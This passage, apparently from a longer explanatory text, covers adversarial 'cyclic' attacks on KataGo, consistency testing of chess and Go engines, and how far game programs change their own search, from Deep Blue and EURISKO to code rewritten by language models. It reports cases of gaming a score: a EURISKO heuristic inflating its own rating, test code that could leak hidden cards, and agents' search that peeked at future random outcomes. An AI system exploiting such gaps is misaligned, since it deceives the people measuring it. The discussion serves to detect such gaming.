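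The last row needs careful interpretation because the transformer had much less training than KataGo. Most of the adversary's compute went into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting it to the transformer took less compute than training the transformer. Without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer.

The team also found that KataGo can be induced to give away two stones for nothing. An adversary trained with only 6 percent of KataGo's training compute won 91 percent of games at 512 visits this way. KataGo plans to capture a stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks such moves as illegal. The attack is less effective against deeper search.

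The versions of the cyclic attack look much alike to a person, and Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against them almost every time. The repaired networks seem to have learned particular ring shapes instead of the general rule.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a cyclic pattern, the original adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70.4 percent of the time and the mixed network 23.9 percent of the time. But nobody had trained this adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's first repair also looked good until Wang and colleagues adapted the attack.

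### The position in 2025 and 2026

The update log on KataGo's training site announces several stronger networks in 2025 and early 2026 but no new defence against cyclic attacks. In the summer of 2026 the project released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, describes fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no results against an adversary. The earlier vision transformer shows that a transformer design alone does not guarantee resistance to adversarial attacks. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator discusses circular groups as an area where Go programs still struggle.

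A match in July 2026 shows roughly how strong KataGo normally is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. Few people had expected him to win. In the deciding game he mostly avoided fighting and secured territory. Shin needed two extra stones to win by good play, while Pelrine could give KataGo nine and still win by using the blind spot, though against an older version.

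### Changing a position without changing its value

Training an adversary takes a great deal of computation. It takes less to alter a position in a way that should not affect its value and check whether the program's score changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that this method is useful when nobody knows the right answer, because it checks only the relation between two answers.

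In chess, swapping the colours of all the pieces, turning the board round and giving the move to the other side should reverse the sign of the score. Mirroring the board from left to right should leave the score unchanged, provided neither side can still castle. If an engine gives a position +0.80 and its mirror image +0.10, at least one score is wrong by 0.35 or more, although the test does not show which.

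*Beyond Accuracy* describes an earlier experiment that ran four such checks on Leela and Stockfish. In three, the score should have stayed the same, and in the fourth it should have changed little after the engine's recommended move. Both engines violated all four. A violation may come from the search rather than the evaluation. For instance, Stockfish's basic inputs already treat a position and its mirror image alike, so a network that used only these inputs would have to give both the same score. The tester should use the single-threaded setup described earlier.

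In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two "meaningless" stones to Go positions, usually deep inside one player's territory. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the estimated chance of winning no more than a pass would. They estimated this chance using a strong program with 800 simulations per move. Because this program might make the same mistake as the program under test, they also made it consider the best move from the original position.

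Adding two stones could make KataGo choose a losing move in 58 percent of a set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games when it used 50 simulations per move. Without search, the success rate was over 90 percent for the networks tested. In one example, KataGo saves four of its own stones when it could have killed a much larger white group. Amateur players checked a selection of the positions and agreed that the move was obviously inferior in 90 percent of them.

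Wang and colleagues object that an opponent could not create these positions in a game. The added stones include one that KataGo would have had to play itself, and anyone who could dictate KataGo's moves could make it resign. This is a good objection if the question is whether someone can beat KataGo, but it matters less to a player who uses KataGo to analyse positions and wants to know whether an irrelevant stone can change its advice.

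A program can also pass every consistency test and still be wrong, because its errors can be consistent. For example, if KataGo misevaluates a cyclic group, it will probably misevaluate the mirror image too.

### Fortresses

Fortresses are a long-known blind spot of this consistent kind in chess. A fortress is a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break into, so the game should be a draw. But if the evaluation function puts the stronger side three pawns ahead, it will usually give nearly the same score after each harmless move. Searching deeper does not correct the score until the lines reach the 50-move rule, which can be up to 100 plies away. Comparing the scores before and after the engine's recommended move does not reveal the error either, because the score hardly changes.

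*Diversifying AI* (2023) includes fortresses in a set of positions that are hard for engines. In one, White has a bishop, a knight and two pawns against two bishops and three pawns, and can draw by reaching a fortress that human players would find fairly familiar. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives an example in which its network finds the only drawing move, a king move to g7, and scores the position as a draw without search. The paper presents this as an idea that the best minimax engines miss. One selected position does not show how reliably the network recognizes fortresses.

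A player who suspects a fortress can let the engine play both sides for 30 or 40 moves. If the score stays high but nothing on the board improves, the advantage may not be real. If few enough pieces remain, an endgame table gives a definite answer.

### Looking for the cause inside KataGo

Researchers found the cyclic fault by playing against KataGo, not by studying its network. They have since found signs of the fault in the network's activations, but no full explanation.

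Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a cyclic position with those on a position where one different stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels, each covering the whole board, differed sharply. On the cyclic position, a repaired version of KataGo differed from the original in the same channels and in a similar way, so these channels are probably connected with the fault. Wang and colleagues did not report the more direct test of altering the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation changes, as researchers later did with the solutions that Leela's last layers override.

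A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero, suggests that the network may count a group's eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, a count could travel all the way round and be added again, making the total too high. Because groups with two or more eyes almost always survive, the network would then rate the group as almost certain to survive. This would explain KataGo's estimates of over 99 percent, but the comment infers the mechanism from the network's outputs and does not identify such a count in the activations.

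It is also uncertain how the fault arises in training. KataGo's developer suspected the convolutional design, but the vision transformer has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. However, Ju and colleagues tested a convolutional network trained on a million human games, and it still lost most of its games from cyclic positions. A network can evidently acquire the fault without self-play, though self-play may make it harder to correct.

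## Establishing what a program can change in its own search

KataGo could lose to the same cyclic attack in game after game because nothing that happened in a game changed its network. Its developers had to add the attack to its training and release new weights. A phrase like "self-improving program" hides such details. To check what it means in a particular case, ask what changes, who or what makes the change, and when. The answers fall into four levels:

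| Level | What changes | Who or what makes the change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which lines the search follows, and how far | Fixed code in the program | During play |
| 2 | Numbers that control the search | Developers or a tuning program | Usually between versions |
| 3 | The network that guides the search, or a learned search procedure | A training procedure | Before play |
| 4 | The search code | Programmers or a system that writes code | Before play |

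A simple check is to copy the program's code, settings and weights before a game and compare them with the files afterward. If they are identical, the program has at most adapted to the positions it met. Stockfish adapts in this way by keeping statistics on which moves have worked well and correcting its network's evaluations. The statistics and corrections change during a game and affect later moves, but fixed code updates them, and the engine clears them for a new game.

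### Deep Blue's fixed and changeable parts

During a game, Deep Blue's code used the credit system described earlier to decide which lines to extend. It also decided how to divide the work between the chess chips and software. If a chip had searched more than 8,000 positions without finishing, the program could abort that search and expand more of the tree in software. Neither kind of decision changed the rules for making later ones.

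The engineers could rewrite the software search, which was ordinary C code. They could not rewrite the chip search, which typically covered the last four or five plies of a middlegame search plus the quiescence search. Campbell and colleagues describe its general form as fixed, with parameters that the team could set. Some were numbers, such as how many checks of a certain kind each side could give in the quiescence search. Others were switches, such as whether to search one ply further after a pawn reached the seventh rank. The team could turn that extension off, but could not add a kind of extension that the chip lacked.

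The chip's design included a way around this limit. Each chip could work with an external FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This could have given the hardware search a transposition table, null-move search, more complicated search control and extra evaluation terms. The team ran out of time and never used the FPGA, so the machine that beat Kasparov had a fixed hardware search even though the design allowed for expansion. Even with the FPGA, the engineers would have made any changes to the search, not the machine.

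### Tuning the numbers

Stockfish's search contains many numbers like the 0.52 and 1.06 in its formula for late move reductions. Their values can't be derived from theory, so the developers tune them on Fishtest. For each number, the tuning program shifts it slightly in a random direction in one copy of the engine and in the opposite direction in another. The two copies play each other, and the program moves every number a little toward the winner's value. It repeats this over tens of thousands of games. The result is a new version of Stockfish, while a copy downloaded earlier stays the same however many games it plays.

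Other programs adjust such numbers while they play. Self-adaptive Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2018, tries different settings during the search and favours those that do well. In tests by Li and colleagues, one version rated highest of 15 existing methods on a set of 360 machine-generated games, but below AlphaZero's selection rule on the study's three other sets. A fixed rule still controls how a program of this kind changes its settings.

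In 2005, Kocsis and others tuned the parameters of an alpha-beta search with a method related to Fishtest's. Guez, Weber and colleagues point out in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) that this tuning did not give the program fine-grained control over individual search decisions. A program has to learn more than a few parameters to gain that control.

### Training the guide or the search itself

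AlphaZero's training changes the network, and so changes which moves the search visits, but the selection rule stays as the programmers wrote it. The same is true of its successor, MuZero. MuZero's search uses a trained network, rather than the rules of the game, to predict what follows a move. A reader of its search log could replay the moves on a board but could not be sure the network's predictions matched the resulting positions.

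Guez and colleagues trained the search procedure as well. Their system, MCTSnet, keeps the outline of Monte Carlo tree search but stores 128 numbers for each position instead of an average value for each move. One network produces these numbers for a new position, and another uses them to pick which move to follow. A third updates them on the way back to the root, and a fourth uses the root's numbers to choose a move.

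The team trained these networks together on 250,000 Sokoban levels to reproduce the moves of a conventional search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move. The hardest part was learning where to search, because one final move depends on many earlier choices. The team therefore credited each simulation mainly with the improvement in the answer that came soon after it.

With 25 simulations per move, the results were:

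| Search | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Conventional search with a trained value network | About 30% |
| Conventional search with trained policy and value networks | About 65% |
| MCTSnet | 84% |

The first of these searches needed about 20 times as many simulations to match MCTSnet. A version of MCTSnet that picked its simulations at random still did reasonably well, so probably much of the gain came from what the system stored and how it combined the results.

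This makes the search harder to explain, because unnamed numbers replace visit counts and averages. The system also doesn't revise its procedure while it plays, because the weights stay fixed after training.

### EURISKO

EURISKO, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, is the best-known early program that revised its own rules. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same form as its other concepts, so heuristics could create, modify and rate other heuristics. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. The fleet consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships, and it won. He won again the next year under changed rules.

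EURISKO revised its heuristics between simulated battles before the tournament, and Lenat took part throughout. In his 1983 article on the program, he reports that he went through its results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the victory and the program about 40 percent.

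The ratings could also go wrong. One heuristic reached nearly the highest possible rating just by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable ideas. Lenat eventually protected a small core of the code so the program could not modify it.

It is hard to judge how much EURISKO achieved by itself, because Lenat did not publish the code and other researchers could not run it for decades. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown gave a reason to doubt that the approach would extend easily. They argued that EURISKO's predecessor, AM, had worked largely because its mathematical concepts were short Lisp programs, in which a small change often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics were longer, and small changes to them seldom produced anything useful.

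### Search code written by language models

Language models reduce this problem because the edits they propose usually make sense as code. In September 2026 Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published a study in which a language model rewrote Monte Carlo tree search. They divided the search into five modules of C++ code, which do the following:

1. Choose which move to follow inside the tree.
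2. Divide the simulations among the moves at the root.
3. Update the values after each simulation.
4. Choose the move to play.
5. Keep parallel threads from all exploring the same line.

The starting code is a minimal version of AlphaZero's search. The model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposes an edit, and the system compiles the new code and tests it in games. Versions that do well become the starting points for further edits. The model also writes heuristics for each of 50 training games. These supply a prior for each move, an estimate of a position's value and, in games with hidden information, guesses about what the player cannot see.

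A good heuristic could make a poor search look strong. The system therefore compares each new search m with a reference search r that uses the same heuristics:

score = (F(m) − F(r)) / (U − F(r))

The first score divides a new search's gain in average result (F) over a reference search by the gain that the best possible result (U) would give. Suppose a win is worth 1, the reference averages 0.2 and the new search averages 0.6. The new search scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, or half the possible gain. A second score measures how much the search improves on playing straight from the priors. When progress against the current opponent stalls, the best program so far becomes the new opponent.

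If the reference already wins almost every game, the denominator is close to zero, so luck can change the score a lot. The system discards such results and moves on to a stronger opponent.

### Checks against cheating

Automatic selection rewards anything that raises the score, as EURISKO had shown. Li and colleagues therefore score only games against the reference search, which gets either the same number of simulations or 2.5 times as many. They ignore results against an opponent that moves at random, because a program can beat such an opponent without planning ahead.

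In a card game, the code that guesses the hidden cards might read them from the simulator's memory. To guard against this, the system plays 20 test games and uses the code to generate ten guesses at each decision after the opening moves. It rejects the code unless every guess is consistent with what the player has seen and leaves the player's legal moves unchanged.

Code that copied the opponent's real cards into every guess would pass this check as the study describes it, because the real cards always agree with what the player has seen. Testing whether the guesses vary when several hands are possible would help catch such code. This leak probably would not explain the results of the study's main comparisons, since competing searches that share the same heuristics would all benefit, but it could make a player look stronger than it is.

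### How well the new searches did

The team ran the whole process five times. Each run tried about 6,400 programs and cost roughly $5,400 in language-model fees at list prices. The team then compared the best search from each run with 15 existing methods, giving every program 50 milliseconds per move. The table shows how often the new searches ranked above AlphaZero's rule, on average over the five runs:

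| Type of game | Number of games | New search ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 50 | 65.2% |
| Designed by people, not used in training | 19 | 62.2% |
| Machine-generated | 360 | 70.4% |
| Played with trained neural networks | 17 | 52.9% |

The gains carried over to games not used in training. But the last row has a standard error of 8 points, so it shows no clear difference. That row is also the case most like Leela, which combines a similar rule with a trained network. The study therefore gives little reason to expect these searches to make Leela stronger.

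The new searches also lost nearly every game against specialized engines at medium and high settings. Against the engines' weakest settings, they scored 32 to 41 percent in Othello but at most 7 percent in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that a better search can improve on the evaluation it has but cannot replace missing knowledge.

In all of these tests, the language model rewrote the search code beforehand, and the code then stayed fixed while the search ran. Li and colleagues describe adaptation during play as an open challenge.

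### The best search rule in plain terms

The team's main example, BIFV-MCTS, ranked first on all four sets of games. It makes four main changes to a rule like AlphaZero's:

- It explores more when there are more legal moves. The weight on exploration rises by 17 percent with 30 moves and by 29 percent with 361.
- It explores 25 percent more in games with hidden information.
- It lowers the default value of untried moves as the search goes on, especially those with low priors. On a scale where 0.5 is an even game, a move with a prior near zero starts at 0.4, falls to 0.2 after 100 visits to the position and eventually approaches 0.
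- If two moves have the same number of visits, it plays the one with the higher average value.

The falling default saves time on bad moves, but it makes the search slower to try a good move that has a very low prior.

The language model almost certainly recalled some parts of its rules, though the combination may be new. Li and colleagues argue that it did not simply recall published programs, because the starting code had a constant exploration weight and no special treatment of untried moves. But the rules from three of the five runs contain the numbers 1.25 and 19,652, which both appear in AlphaZero's published formula for this weight. The model's instructions also suggested adjusting exploration to the number of moves.

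### Agents that built a Hearthstone player

*Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AutoTavern, a system in which language-model agents developed a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds. In this game, eight players buy teams of characters that then fight automatically. No complete simulator of the current game existed, so the agents wrote one in about 63,000 lines of code. They also built training opponents, ran about 10,000 experiments and produced 23 versions of the program in 20 days. People sent them 418 messages, some of which set goals or settled unclear rules.

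Ma and Wang call AutoTavern self-improving, but the improvement is in its research process. When the agents trace an error to their own methods, they record a lesson for later sessions or add a new check, but they do not rewrite their own code. The player is a separate neural network with 18 million parameters, which the agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method. In live games it chooses each action without a tree search, and a person presses the key it indicates. Each version plays with fixed weights until the agents replace it.

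The final version won 41.5 percent of its simulated test games, up from 1.9 percent for the first. On the game's public ladder, successive versions raised the player's rating from 6,000 to about 15,000, which put it in the server's top 100. Its average finishing place in its last 20 ladder records was 1.60, compared with 2.34 for the ten highest-rated players, who probably faced stronger opponents. Both averages are estimated from rating changes.

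The agents also tried adding search, which seemed to raise the share of first places by 23.6 percentage points. The search looked ahead by copying the current game, including the state of the random-number generator, so the copy revealed which characters the shop would actually offer and how the fights would turn out. When the agents gave each copy new random numbers, the gain disappeared. The measured change was −0.65 points, with an uncertainty of 1.14. Anyone testing a change to a search in a game of chance should check for this kind of leak.

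### Whether rewritten code is easier to read

Li and colleagues' search rules are far easier to read than the weights of a network. BIFV-MCTS fits on a few pages, and a programmer can work through any of its choices by hand and check the developers' claims about it. For example, the developers describe its tie-break as stronger than those in three other runs because it adds as much as 0.1 to a move's visit count, while the others add much less. Visit counts are whole numbers, so a bonus of 0.1 can change the choice only when two moves have exactly the same count, and the smaller bonuses generally have the same effect.

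Names in the code can be misleading, however. The default for untried moves starts from a variable called "parent_q", whose name suggests the average value of the current position. The search stores values with the moves, not with the position, so after the first visit the variable always gives the same neutral value. A reader who trusted the name would think that the default depends on how well the player is doing, and would have to read other parts of the program to find the mistake.

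Nor does a clear rule come with a reliable reason. It sounds sensible to explore more when information is hidden, but removing that part improved the results on three of the four sets of games. The team removed each part in turn and measured how often the search ranked above the 15 existing methods. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Part removed | Training games | Other human-designed games | Machine-generated games | Games with neural networks |
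|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exploration with more moves | −8.5 | −0.4 | +5.3 | −5.3 |
| More exploration with hidden information | +10.5 | +10.6 | +5.0 | −1.0 |
| Falling default for untried moves | +9.2 | +13.9 | +5.9 | −5.8 |
| Tie-break by value | +9.0 | −5.7 | +4.9 | −2.4 |

Every part helped when the search used neural networks, though some effects were small. On the machine-generated games, however, removing any one part helped. Li and colleagues suggest that some parts may suit a fixed number of simulations, as in training, better than the 50-millisecond limit in the tests, but they did not check this. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, particularly for the tie-break, which matters only when two moves have the same number of visits.

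Readable search code, like a search log, doesn't explain a neural network's evaluations. Similarly, a programmer can read the Hearthstone agents' simulator to find out what a card does, but the player's reason for buying that card is encoded in its 18 million weights.
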